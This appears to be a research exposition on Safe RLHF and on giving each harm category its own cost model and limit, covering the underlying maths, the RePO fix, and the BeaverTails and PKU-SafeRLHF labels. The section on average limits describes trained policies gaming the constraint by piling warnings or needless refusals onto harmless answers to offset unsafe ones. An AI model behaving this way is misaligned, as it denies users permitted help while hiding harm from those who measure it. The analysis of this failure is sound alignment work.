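# Separate cost models and constraints for each harm category in language model alignment

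## One reward, one cost and one limit: how Safe RLHF works

Safe reinforcement learning from human feedback (Safe RLHF) trains a language model to give helpful answers while keeping their average harmfulness under a set limit. A team at Peking University introduced it in October 2023. The original method uses a single measure of harm for violence, fraud, breaches of privacy and every other kind of unsafe content. An extension splits that measure, giving each category of harm its own cost and limit. The reasons for splitting it, and many of the resulting difficulties, come from how the single-limit version works.

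### Learning from preferences

Safe RLHF builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for fitting a language model to human judgements. RLHF starts with a model that developers have already fine-tuned on example instructions and answers. This model is called a policy, and it assigns a probability π(y | x) to each possible answer y to a prompt x. The starting model, called the reference policy π_ref, also serves as a fixed point of comparison during training.

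Human annotators then look at pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. To turn these choices into a score, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every answer has a numerical score r(x, y), and that the chance of an annotator preferring answer y_w to answer y_l depends on the gap between their scores:

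P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The reward model is a neural network that learns r from the annotators' choices. Training minimises the average of −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) over all the pairs, which makes the observed choices as probable as possible.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score changes no prediction, and a reward of zero has no meaning of its own. The model also assumes that preferences form a consistent ranking, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes. If annotators tend to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores fits their preferences.

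In the last stage the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The objective is

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own answers. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) over those same answers. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the trained policy favours answers that the reference policy would seldom give. Developers include it because the reward model is only an approximation. A policy that trains too hard against a learned score can raise the score while its answers get worse, a failure known as overoptimisation.

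The weight β sets how far the policy may travel. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives an equation linking the reward to the best possible policy, which rearranges to

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

with Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The ideal result of RLHF is thus the reference policy with its probabilities reweighted. At β = 1, an extra point of reward multiplies an answer's relative probability by about 2.7; at β = 0.5, by about 7.4.

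### A second score, for harm

A single preference label works poorly when one answer is better by one standard and worse by another. Suppose a user asks how to become a serial killer, and one answer refuses while the other sets out a plan. The plan follows the instruction more fully but the refusal is safer, so an annotator who must pick one winner has to decide privately how much each quality counts.

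In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had annotators label each answer safe or unsafe, with "safe" meaning free of risk in all 14 listed harm categories. The annotators then ranked the answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Agreement among annotators was 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when annotators gave one overall preference for answers from the same round.

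The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings train a cost model, which gives more harmful answers higher scores. Unlike the reward, the cost needs a meaningful zero, because a limit on harm only works if we can tell which side of it an answer is on. Dai and colleagues therefore trained the cost model on the safe and unsafe labels as well as the rankings, so that unsafe answers tend to score above zero and safe ones below.

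The safety labels were essential. In the conference version of *Safe RLHF* (2024), Dai, Pan and colleagues also trained a cost model on rankings alone. It predicted 69.5% of preferences correctly but only 55.4% of the safety labels, and the scores of safe and unsafe answers overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them. With the labels included, the first-round cost model classified 95.62% of test answers correctly, and accuracy in the two later rounds was about 85%.

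Given a reward r and a cost c, the natural requirement is that c(x, y) be at most zero for every answer the policy might give. Dai and colleagues wrote this down first and then gave it up, because reinforcement learning offers no easy way to guarantee anything about every possible answer. They put a requirement on the average in its place:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d

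The budget, d, is the highest average cost the constraint allows. (The original paper gives d the opposite sign.) The team set the budget at 0 in the first round of training and at −3 in the second and third, so in those later rounds the average answer had to be on the safe side of the boundary by some margin. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) still calls this formulation the standard constrained objective for RLHF, and uses reward and cost models released by the Peking University team in its own language model experiment.

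### The multiplier and the training loop

Reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a score and have no built-in means of respecting a side condition. Safe RLHF gets round this with a Lagrangian, a classical device that moves the constraint into the objective as a penalty with an adjustable weight:

L(π, λ) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ · ( E[c(x, y)] − d ), with λ ≥ 0

The weight λ is the multiplier. Policy training updates the model to increase L, and a separate step, the dual update, changes λ to decrease L. If the average cost is over budget, the bracket is positive and a larger λ lowers L, so the dual update raises λ and harm counts more in the next policy step. Once the average cost is under budget, the bracket is negative, so λ falls and helpfulness counts relatively more.

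One pass through the loop runs as follows. The current policy answers a batch of prompts, and the two frozen models give each answer a reward and a cost. The policy then takes a step with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that restricts how much a single update can change the model. Apart from the KL term, the quantity it increases is

( r − λ · c ) / (1 + λ)

The division keeps the step size steady when λ is large. It would also shrink the KL penalty if that penalty were attached to the reward alone, so Dai and colleagues split the penalty, subtracting half from the reward and adding half to the cost. The combined penalty is then β/2 per unit of divergence from π_ref, whatever the value of λ.

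The dual update comes next. The system keeps a moving average of recent costs as its estimate of E[c] and adjusts the logarithm of the multiplier, which keeps λ positive:

ln λ_new = ln λ + α · λ · ( E[c] − d )

In the third round, the team used a step size α of 0.04 and a starting multiplier λ of 1. With those values, an average cost two points above the limit raises λ from 1 to about 1.08 in one update, and an average cost two points below the limit lowers it to about 0.92.

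Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of this procedure on Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, collecting new data and training new reward and cost models each time. On their evaluation prompts, the share of answers that human annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human ratings of helpfulness rose. These gains cannot all be credited to the constraint, because from the second round on, researchers also attacked the model by hand and added the prompts that worked to the training data. Some of the evaluation prompts came from a held-out tenth of those attacks.

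To test the multiplier itself, the team trained further models on r − ν · c with a fixed weight ν, trying seven values from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 and below or 5 and above improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. The middle values of 1 and 2 still did worse than the multiplier that adjusts during training, in comparisons that GPT-4 judged. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value would lead to the same best policy. In practice, the adjusting multiplier lets developers set a cost limit instead of guessing the weight, which is a modest convenience with one cost and a much larger one with ten.

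### What an average limit permits

Constraining the average cost instead of the cost of every answer made the problem solvable, but it also lets a policy pass when some of its answers are unsafe. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this weakness safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a policy's answer to one prompt has a cost of −10 and its answer to another has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which is under a budget of zero even though the second answer is unsafe.

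Harmless answers can offset harmful ones in the average because the cost model scores them below zero. Adding warnings to an already harmless answer, or refusing a reasonable request, can lower the score further and make up for a harmful answer elsewhere. The dual update then makes the problem worse. When the average satisfies the limit, the multiplier falls, and so does the pressure on answers that are still harmful.

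Peng and colleagues tested this on prompts where Alpaca-7B met the average limit before any safety training, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Safe RLHF brought no further improvement on these prompts. In the last steps of their training logs, about a third of each batch of 128 answers was still unsafe under Safe RLHF, compared with a handful under the method they propose.

That method, rectified policy optimisation (RePO), replaces each cost c with max(c, 0). A safe answer now counts as zero however safe it is, so it can't offset an unsafe one. In the two-prompt example, the average becomes (0 + 5) / 2 = 2.5, which counts as a violation. In practice, the algorithm splits each batch by the sign of the cost. It trains on the safe answers for helpfulness alone, and on the unsafe ones for helpfulness minus a penalty weighted by λ. Unlike the multiplier in Safe RLHF, λ can never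 fall, because the average used to update it is never negative. It grows as long as any violations remain, up to a cap that the developers choose.

Peng and colleagues compared the methods on two small models. The table gives the average cost, the share of answers that the cost model scored as safe, and the share that GPT-4 judged safe on a partly different set of about 500 prompts.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe (cost model) | Safe (GPT-4) |
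|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B | instruction tuning only | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

The Safe RLHF rows show how answers well under the limit can offset answers over it. On Llama3.2-3B, the average cost was almost seven points below the limit of zero, yet 23% of the answers exceeded it. RePO produced a higher share of safe answers without reducing helpfulness. Its average reward rose slightly on both models, whereas Safe RLHF's fell.

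It is harder to say how much of the improvement comes from removing compensation. On Llama3.2-3B, RePO also reached a far lower average cost, and the two methods used different learning rates, so some of the gain may reflect harder training in general. The Alpaca-7B results are stronger evidence in one respect, because the average costs nearly match and the share of unsafe responses still drops from 9.4% to 3.9% with RePO. But for that comparison, Peng and colleagues used a Safe RLHF model released by the Peking University team instead of training one alongside their own.

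Results from a different method also suggest that lowering the average cost and increasing the share of safe answers are different goals. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs by comparing it with that of the reference policy, and can put extra weight on the worst answers. On Qwen2.5-3B, the cost model classified 97% of answers as safe for a version that put weight only on the costliest tail, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF, even though that version had a higher average cost. Another version, which put all the weight on a single point of the distribution, averaged 88%, with wide variation between runs.

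Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that constraining every answer makes training focus on the single worst violation, which they expect to be brittle. They keep the average and apply a fixed penalty to any excess over the budget. In the two-prompt example their penalty is zero, so one answer can still offset the other. Their objection applies to the strict rule that Dai and colleagues abandoned, but less to RePO as Peng and colleagues run it, which averages the violations and caps the weight. HC-RLHF, which *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists among the successors of Safe RLHF, requires high statistical confidence that the limit holds, but greater confidence in an average doesn't stop one answer from offsetting another.

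### One limit for each kind of harm

RePO stops safe answers from offsetting unsafe ones, but it ignores what kind of harm the remaining violations involve. The 72.03% in the table above is an average over quite different prompts. GPT-4 judged that the RePO-trained Alpaca-7B answered safely on 94% of prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset that also supplied its training prompts. The figure was 84.7% for malicious instructions, 66.7% for prompts that invite hateful speech and 49% for prompts about physical safety. Training did not use these groups of test prompts as categories, and unfamiliar prompts may explain some of the spread. Still, a single cost does not separate kinds of harm, so it could not have shown during training that physical safety was so far behind.

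Low harm in some categories can offset high harm in another, just as safe answers can offset harmful ones. If a model gives harmful answers to 1% of violence prompts, 1% of fraud prompts and 13% of privacy prompts, and the three categories are equally common, its overall harm rate is 5%, the same as if the rate were 5% in every category. The problem is worse when some categories are rare, because a model can fail on every prompt in a category that makes up 1% of prompts and add only one percentage point to the overall rate. Rectifying the costs does not help, because fifteen equally bad violations incur the same penalty whether they are spread evenly across categories or fall almost entirely in one.

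The direct remedy is to give each category its own cost and its own budget. With K categories, a cost c_k for each and a budget d_k for each, the training problem becomes

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

subject to E[c_k(x, y)] ≤ d_k for every k = 1, …, K

With K = 1 this is Safe RLHF again. In the example, a budget of 5% for each category would leave violence and fraud within their limits and put privacy eight points over, and no improvement in the other two could make up the difference. Each constraint also gets a multiplier λ_k, so pressure can rise on privacy alone:

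L(π, λ_1, …, λ_K) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − Σ_k λ_k · ( E[c_k(x, y)] − d_k )

Dai and colleagues introduce Safe RLHF through constrained Markov decision processes, a framework that allows any number of costs and thresholds, but they use only one of each. Later theoretical work covers the general case. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) assigns a non-negative multiplier to each constrained objective, and *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives limits on toxicity, deception and privacy violations as example constraints. The experiments described so far, on Safe RLHF, RePO and the distribution-based method, all used a single cost in training. They show that averages permit compensation, but they did not test how well a set of category limits would prevent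 it.

Separate limits still allow answers within a category to offset each other. If c_k can be negative, a very cautious answer to one privacy question can compensate for a leak in another. Developers could replace negative values of c_k with zero, as RePO does, or define c_k as a probability of harm, which would make d_k the highest harm rate they will accept in category k.

The same formulation can handle severity. Developers can let k index grades of harm, such as minor, moderate and severe, and set the smallest budget for severe harm, so that a fall in minor harms cannot offset a rise in severe ones. They can also let k index combinations of category and severity, with separate constraints for severe and minor privacy violations, though this increases K.

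## Datasets that label harm by category and severity

A separate limit on privacy harm, for example, requires data showing which answers violate privacy. The Peking University team behind Safe RLHF has released two large text datasets that label the kinds of harm in each answer, BeaverTails in 2023 and PKU-SafeRLHF in 2024. PKU-SafeRLHF also includes severity ratings. In both datasets, however, annotators compared the harmlessness of answers only overall, not by category, which limits what a developer can learn about any one category.

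### BeaverTails

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) built BeaverTails from questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers, many of them from a collection by the AI company Anthropic. They had Alpaca-7B answer each question several times. The larger of their two releases covers 16,851 prompts and 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs. Between three and four crowdworkers labelled each pair on average, producing the 333,963 annotations usually quoted as the dataset's size.

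Annotators judged each question and answer together, so a dangerous question followed by an answer that removed the danger counted as safe. They checked each pair against 14 categories of harm and could flag more than one. As in Safe RLHF, a single flag was enough to make the pair unsafe.

The categories were originally meant to help annotators reach that single verdict. In the first two weeks, annotators judged safety and ranked the answers in one pass, and they disagreed so much about what made an answer harmless that a large part of the rankings was unusable. Ji and colleagues then split the work into two stages. Annotators first answered a yes-or-no question for each category, then ranked the answers to each prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Agreement in quality checks rose by about 15%.

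In the finished dataset, annotators agreed on 81.68% of the safe and unsafe labels but on only 60.91% of the harmlessness comparisons. Random labelling in the same proportions would produce about 51% agreement on the labels, and random choices would produce 50% on the comparisons. Annotators also had to rank every safe answer above every unsafe one, so their safety labels determined some of the comparisons. Agreement about which of two unsafe answers was worse is therefore probably below 60.91%. The team did not report agreement for individual categories.

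The categories vary widely in size. *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models* (2024), a study of a different safety technique, gives the counts for the training and test portions. The table below combines them and shows each total as a share of the roughly 185,000 unsafe annotations.

| Category | Annotations | Share of unsafe annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Violence, aiding and abetting, incitement | 88,589 | 47.9% |
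| Non-violent unethical behaviour | 66,721 | 36.1% |
| Financial crime, property crime, theft | 32,159 | 17.4% |
| Hate speech, offensive language | 30,100 | 16.3% |
| Discrimination, stereotype, injustice | 26,778 | 14.5% |
| Drug abuse, weapons, banned substances | 18,577 | 10.0% |
| Privacy violation | 16,517 | 8.9% |
| Controversial topics, politics | 10,214 | 5.5% |
| Sexually explicit, adult content | 7,617 | 4.1% |
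| Misinformation on ethics, law and safety | 4,243 | 2.3% |
| Animal abuse | 3,920 | 2.1% |
| Terrorism, organised crime | 2,735 | 1.5% |
| Self-harm | 2,256 | 1.2% |
| Child abuse | 1,840 | 1.0% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because an unsafe annotation has about 1.7 categories on average. Child abuse is the rarest category, with one annotation for every 48 that mention violence. Since several people labelled each pair, its 1,840 annotations may represent only about 550 distinct answers, and 176 of them are in the test portion. A model that never flagged child abuse would agree with more than 99% of the dataset's annotations.

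Giving rare examples more weight in training can help. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to sort prompts into seven harm categories. The scarcest was self-harm, with about 1,300 examples. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of flagged items that deserve the flag) with recall (the share of deserving items that get flagged). In a test on one small network, removing the extra weight on rare categories cut the F1 for self-harm from 0.573 to 0.196. No other change they tried had a comparable effect. Extra weight doesn't add variety, though, and a few hundred answers can show only some of the ways a model might cause harm.

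### PKU-SafeRLHF

The later dataset, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), relied much more on language models. Models wrote 77.6% of its 44,600 prompts, taking one harm category at a time and producing three prompts of increasing severity. Three models from the Llama family then wrote the answers. The dataset contains 265,000 labelled question-answer pairs and 166,800 comparisons between answers to the same prompt. The version presented at ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference, gives the same totals (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025).

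PKU-SafeRLHF has 19 harm categories: national security, insults, discrimination, public health, copyright, violence, drugs, privacy, economic crime, mental manipulation, human trafficking, physical harm, sexual content, cybercrime, public order, environmental damage, psychological harm, white-collar crime and animal abuse. It has more categories than BeaverTails, but child abuse, self-harm and terrorism, the three rarest categories in BeaverTails, no longer have their own labels. In the guidelines, exploitation of children appears under sexual content, suicide under psychological harm and terrorism under several headings. A developer who wants a separate budget for child abuse would have to use BeaverTails or relabel the answers.

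GPT-4 proposed harm categories and a severity level for each pair, with a written analysis, and 28 human annotators used its suggestions to refine their own judgements. GPT-4 also did the first quality check, on a fifth of the labels, and then human inspectors and finally researchers checked smaller samples. Agreement between the groups, counting GPT-4 as one, ranged from 82.3% to 88.2%. These figures are hard to compare with those for BeaverTails, because people who have read the same suggestion are likely to agree more often than people working alone.

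### What counts as severe

PKU-SafeRLHF defines severity by how far the harm reaches and what response it would require. The last column gives the dataset's own examples for the privacy category.

| Level | Impact | Response needed | Privacy example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight discomfort or limited social impact, with no law broken | Simple personal measures | Revealing a friend's contact details by accident |
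| Moderate | Noticeable damage to individuals, even death, and possibly a breach of the law | Government or professional help | Disclosing someone's health or financial records |
| Severe | Harm to groups, such as mass casualties or large economic losses | National or international resources | Leaking millions of people's records |

Severe harm, under this definition, means large-scale harm. The death of one person counts as moderate harm, so a strict budget for severe harm alone would not cover instructions for killing an individual. In one worked example from the annotation guidelines, an answer suggests luring a schoolmate into an alley and beating him with an iron rod. The guidelines grade this as minor because the injuries would probably not threaten his life, although the definition of minor harm excludes anything illegal.

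A classifier that Ji and colleagues trained on the labels performed worse on minor and severe harm than on moderate harm. Its F1 was 0.49 for minor harm, 0.81 for moderate and 0.67 for severe. Its recall on severe harm was 0.64, so it missed more than a third of the severe cases, for which a developer would probably set the tightest budget.

The team has since extended this kind of labelling to models that take both images and text. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces BeaverTails-V, a dataset with about 32,000 prompts and 20 harm categories in nine groups. Annotators found it difficult to label images as safe or unsafe because they noticed different things in the same image. The researchers added minor, moderate and severe labels partly to reduce this inconsistency. They also scored answers from −3 to +3, with negative scores for harmful answers, 0 or 1 for a bare refusal,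 and 2 or 3 for a refusal that adds warnings or advice.

Severity grades seem to have helped even with deciding whether content was safe. A classifier trained only on safe and unsafe labels was right 78% of the time and wrongly flagged 47% of safe content. With graded labels, accuracy rose to 85% and the share of safe content wrongly flagged fell to 20%. Severity labels can therefore be useful even when the exact grade is unreliable.

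BeaverTails-V grades severity differently from PKU-SafeRLHF, based largely on how directly an image shows or encourages harm. It grades a picture of a physical assault on one person as severe, whereas PKU-SafeRLHF reserves that grade for harm to groups. A developer who pooled the two datasets under a single budget for severe harm would be limiting a mixture of large-scale harm and graphic content. The last four severity definitions in the image guidelines also do not match the last four categories in the list. The definitions cover disturbing visuals, scientific misinformation, alcohol and drug abuse, and child exploitation, while the categories are two kinds of horror content, pornography, and sexual crimes.

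### One comparison for every kind of harm

In BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, annotators labeled the harm categories of each answer separately, but compared pairs of answers on harmlessness across all categories at once. They did not judge which of two answers was worse in a single category, such as privacy or violence.

An overall harm ranking can be a misleading substitute for a ranking within one category. Suppose a user wants revenge on a former business partner. One answer reveals the partner's home address, and the other explains how to empty the partner's bank account without using any private information. An annotator might reasonably rank the first answer as less harmful overall, although it is clearly worse on privacy. A privacy cost model trained on that overall ranking would learn to assign the first answer the lower cost.

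When two answers have the same category and severity labels, the labels cannot show which category of harm made one answer worse. In an example from PKU-SafeRLHF, a user asks how to hack into a government database and steal classified information. Both answers recommend emails that trick staff into opening malicious files. Both are labeled as national security and cybercrime harms, and both are rated severe. Annotators judged one answer less harmful, but the data do not record whether the difference lay in the threat to national security, the hacking advice or both.

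The severity grade has the same limitation, because annotators gave one grade to the whole answer. Another example, which explains how to bribe an official, is labeled as privacy violation, economic crime and white-collar crime, with a single grade of moderate harm. It isn't clear that the privacy violation alone would be moderate. This makes it much harder to set a separate budget for each combination of category and severity. The guidelines describe 55 such combinations (three levels for each of 19 categories, except that copyright has no severe level and human trafficking has no minor one). Only answers with a single category can be matched directly to a combination.

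A missing label is ambiguous too, because the PKU-SafeRLHF guidelines let annotators leave out lesser harms when an answer involves harms of very different seriousness. For example, if an answer causes significant violence and physical harm but only minor psychological and economic harm, the guidelines recommend labelling just the violence and physical harm. An answer without a privacy label may therefore contain a minor privacy violation. If developers treat every missing label as proof of safety, their cost models will learn to overlook minor harms that occur alongside major ones.

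The comparisons between safe answers mostly reflect qualities other than harm. Under the BeaverTails instructions, annotators rank a refusal higher if it adds guidance, facts, or legal and moral reasons. These preferences may contribute to compensation by rewarding extra warnings, but they are of little help in scoring an answer for fraud or privacy.

Later releases have kept the broad goals of helpfulness and safety. BeaverTails-V has separate comparisons for each, but its safety comparison covers all 20 harm categories together. *Data for: Evol-Preference*, an extension of BeaverTails released in December 2025, aims to improve usefulness and harmlessness in general.

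### How distinct the categories are

Separate cost models are most useful when the harm categories apply to different answers. If two labels nearly always appear together, their constraints will penalize the same answers and push the policy in the same direction twice.

In PKU-SafeRLHF, the labels for economic crime and white-collar crime have a correlation of 0.55, so one accounts for only about 30% of the variation in the other. Ji and colleagues also found clear associations between insults and discrimination and between privacy violations and cybercrime. Most other pairs had low or negative correlations. These results support separate costs for most categories, though developers might want to merge a few pairs.

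Some of the overlap comes from the way the categories are defined. In BeaverTails, discrimination and hate speech have a correlation of 0.408, and violence has a notable correlation with non-violent unethical behaviour. The violence category also covers incitement and help with crimes that need no physical force, which helps explain both the second correlation and why the category appears in almost half of the unsafe annotations. The instructions also list money laundering under both financial crime and organised crime, and rape under both violence and sexually explicit content. A budget for violence based on these labels would also limit much non-violent crime.

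Ji and colleagues describe a trade-off between how narrow harm categories are and how independent they remain. Narrower categories produce more borderline cases, which the annotators did not always resolve in the same way. The team's classifier distinguished safe from unsafe pairs with 93% accuracy, but it predicted the exact set of categories only 71.3% of the time. A prediction that finds two of an answer's three categories counts as a failure on this measure, so accuracy on a single category could be considerably higher. The researchers attribute the weaker results in some categories to annotator bias and to overlap between categories.

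The choice of labeller can also hide overlap between harm categories. da Cruz Filho and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, to label about 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets, including BeaverTails. In the part of the collection that allows commercial use, only 13 of 25,997 unsafe prompts received two categories. In the rest, which contains the BeaverTails prompts, none did. BeaverTails' own annotators assigned an average of 1.7 categories per unsafe item. The comparison is not exact, since they judged answers as well as questions, but the gap suggests that Llama Guard 3 tends to assign one category even when several apply. If a prompt involves both fraud and a privacy violation, its labels will usually inform only one of the two costs.

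In the same study, da Cruz Filho and colleagues also attribute weak categories partly to poor definitions. On a benchmark with separately obtained labels, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 scored an F1 of 0.775 for physical harm but only 0.416 for harmful advice and 0.384 for non-violent crime. Harmful advice scored even lower on the full set of test prompts, with an F1 of about 0.20 and recall near 0.14. Every model they tested failed on harmful advice, from networks with about 4 million parameters to the 8-billion-parameter classifier, so they conclude that the category is at fault, not the size of the models.

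Their evidence for this is weaker than the range of model sizes suggests. The small models learned from Llama Guard 3's labels and are likely to share its systematic errors, so their results are not independent of its results. The researchers also converted the benchmark's labels from other category systems without checking how well the converted labels match human judgement.

The kinds of mistakes provide better support. Models usually classified harmful advice as safe or as non-violent crime. The team had widened an established category for dangerous medical, legal and financial advice to include other harm given as advice. Llama Guard 3 had no matching code for the added material, so the small models had little chance to learn it. The researchers propose returning to the narrower definition and classifying advice on how to commit an act under the act itself. Advice on committing fraud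 would then count as fraud, and fewer answers would fall under both a fraud budget and an advice budget.

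## Turning the labels into one cost per category

BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF have no comparisons of responses within a single harm category. A cost model for one category therefore has less training signal than Safe RLHF's overall cost model and needs a different training loss.

### From comparisons to classifiers

Safe RLHF's cost model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt. Let y_w be the more harmful answer in a pair and y_l the less harmful one. Let s be +1 for an answer that annotators labelled unsafe and −1 for one they labelled safe. Dai and colleagues minimise the average, over all pairs, of

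−log σ( c(x, y_w) − c(x, y_l) ) − log σ( s_w · c(x, y_w) ) − log σ( s_l · c(x, y_l) )

The first term comes from the harmlessness rankings and the other two from the safety labels. All three fit the Bradley-Terry model if we imagine an extra answer on the boundary between safe and unsafe, with a cost of zero. Labeling an answer unsafe then means ranking it as more harmful than this imaginary one.

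For a single category k, the labels supply s_k, which is +1 if annotators flagged the category and −1 if they did not. With no rankings for the category, the first term has no data. What remains is the ordinary loss for a yes-or-no classifier:

−log σ( s_k · f_k(x, y) )

Here f_k is the network's raw output, and σ(f_k) is its estimate of the probability that annotators would flag category k. Developers can use either one as the cost c_k. The raw output can be negative, so negative costs on some responses can offset positive costs on others, as in Safe RLHF. Using the probability prevents this because it is never negative. A budget of 0.02 then corresponds to a 2% harm rate, as long as the probabilities are accurate.

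However, using probabilities as costs makes it hard to distinguish between answers with high raw outputs. Raw outputs of 4 and 8 correspond to probabilities of 0.982 and 0.9997, so a policy barely lowers its cost by moving from the worse answer to the better one. The labels provide little help, because an answer that reveals someone's phone number and one that reveals their full medical history both count as privacy violations, and the classifier's loss doesn't distinguish between them.

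Developers could recover some of the missing comparisons. If privacy is the only label on both answers in a pair, the overall harmlessness ranking is probably a ranking on privacy, so developers can use it in the pairwise term. Pairs in which only one answer has the privacy label are less useful, because the labels already show which answer is worse on privacy.

Dai and colleagues found that the comparisons mattered. Harmlessness improved much less when they trained a policy with the raw output of a plain safety classifier as the cost than when they used the full cost model. This suggests that category costs may also work less well, because they have to rely mainly on classification. But a later study reached the opposite conclusion.

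### The case against preference-trained costs

In Certifiable Safe RLHF (CS-RLHF), Pandit and colleagues replace Safe RLHF's cost model with a classifier because they think rankings distort the scores. With n answers to a prompt, there are n(n − 1)/2 comparisons but only n safety labels, so the comparisons should outweigh the labels as n grows. In their worked example, annotators consistently rank one safe answer as more harmful than an even safer one, which has a cost of −0.9. With five answers, the first answer gets a cost of about +0.1, which wrongly marks it as unsafe.

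This calculation counts each safety label once per answer. The loss that Dai and colleagues published counts it once per comparison, so the label of an answer that appears in four comparisons is counted four times. With that weighting, the cost of the answer in the example converges to −0.45, which correctly classifies it as safe. The comparisons still raise the cost, but their effect does not outgrow that of the labels as the number of answers increases.

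Pandit and colleagues also argue that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to alarming words instead of meaning. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a lock during a jailbreak. The language model replies that it can't be done without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. Safe RLHF's cost model scored this harmless answer at 0.80, which counts as unsafe, while the CS-RLHF classifier, whose scores run from 0 to 1, scored it close to zero. Another user asks how to use social engineering, or tricking people into revealing information, to get sensitive data from government databases. The language model refuses and calls the practice dangerous and unethical. Safe RLHF's cost model gave this refusal 0.70, and the classifier gave it 0.35.

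The classifier is a version of Llama-2-7B-chat in which the researchers retrained only the top six layers and added an output for the probability of harm. They trained it on 2,500 labelled examples, including harmless answers that contain words such as "hacking". They then tested the classifier and Safe RLHF's cost model on answers to XSTest, a benchmark with 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 200 harmful ones. On answers written by a Safe RLHF policy, the classifier was right for 225 of the harmless prompts and 187 of the harmful ones, while Safe RLHF's cost model was right for 18 of the harmless prompts and 14 of the harmful ones.

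Sensitivity to keywords is only one possible reason why Safe RLHF's cost model labels nearly everything unsafe in these results. Pandit and colleagues also tested the model on 1,000 examples from Safe RLHF's own test data, which had not been selected for misleading words. It flagged all 534 unsafe answers but also 422 of the 466 safe ones, an accuracy of about 58%. Dai and colleagues had reported about 86% for a cost model trained on data from all three of their rounds. A misplaced zero point or mismatched text formatting could also make the model flag safe answers as unsafe. A fairer test of the keyword explanation would compare safe answers that differ only in whether they contain the suspect words.

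The classifier led to safer policies. When the researchers swapped in the new cost model but kept Safe RLHF's adjustable multiplier, the share of answers that human evaluators judged safe rose from 64.0% to 75.3% on the team's own prompts. On JailbreakBench, a public set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, it rose from 57.0% to 71.0%. A cost model without comparisons can therefore work well. But the swap changed the loss, the training examples and the underlying network all at once, so it's unclear whether removing the comparisons caused the improvement.

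Reliance on keywords could be a bigger problem for category costs than for an overall cost, because each category has its own vocabulary. A privacy classifier might perform well in training just by detecting words like "password" and "home address". To prevent this, its negative examples should include safe answers that use those words, such as instructions for changing a password. They should also include harmful answers unrelated to privacy, or the classifier may learn to detect harm in general.

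### Separate networks, shared networks and written rules

The most direct design is to train a separate network for each category. A network with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 14 networks would need about 196 gigabytes. Pandit and colleagues needed three to five hours on four data-centre GPUs to train their classifier, so training 14 would take 168 to 280 GPU-hours, roughly as much as the 232 to 240 they report for a full training cycle. If all the classifiers shared the frozen lower layers and each had its own top six, together they would need about as much memory as three and a half full networks.

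Separate networks also make rare categories harder to learn. A network for child abuse, the rarest category in BeaverTails, would have few positive examples from which to learn what a harmful answer looks like, including features shared with other kinds of harm.

A shared network with one output per category, often called a multi-head model, avoids most of these drawbacks. If the network's internal representation has 4,096 numbers, each extra output adds only about 4,100 parameters. Examples from every category train the shared layers, so the output for a rare category can use what those layers learned from common ones. Each output needs its own yes-or-no probability, because one answer can involve several kinds of harm.

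The disadvantage of sharing layers is that the outputs can fail together. If the shared layers represent a disguised harmful answer as harmless, every category's cost will be low, and the violation won't count against any constraint. Separately trained networks should have fewer errors in common, but this isn't guaranteed.

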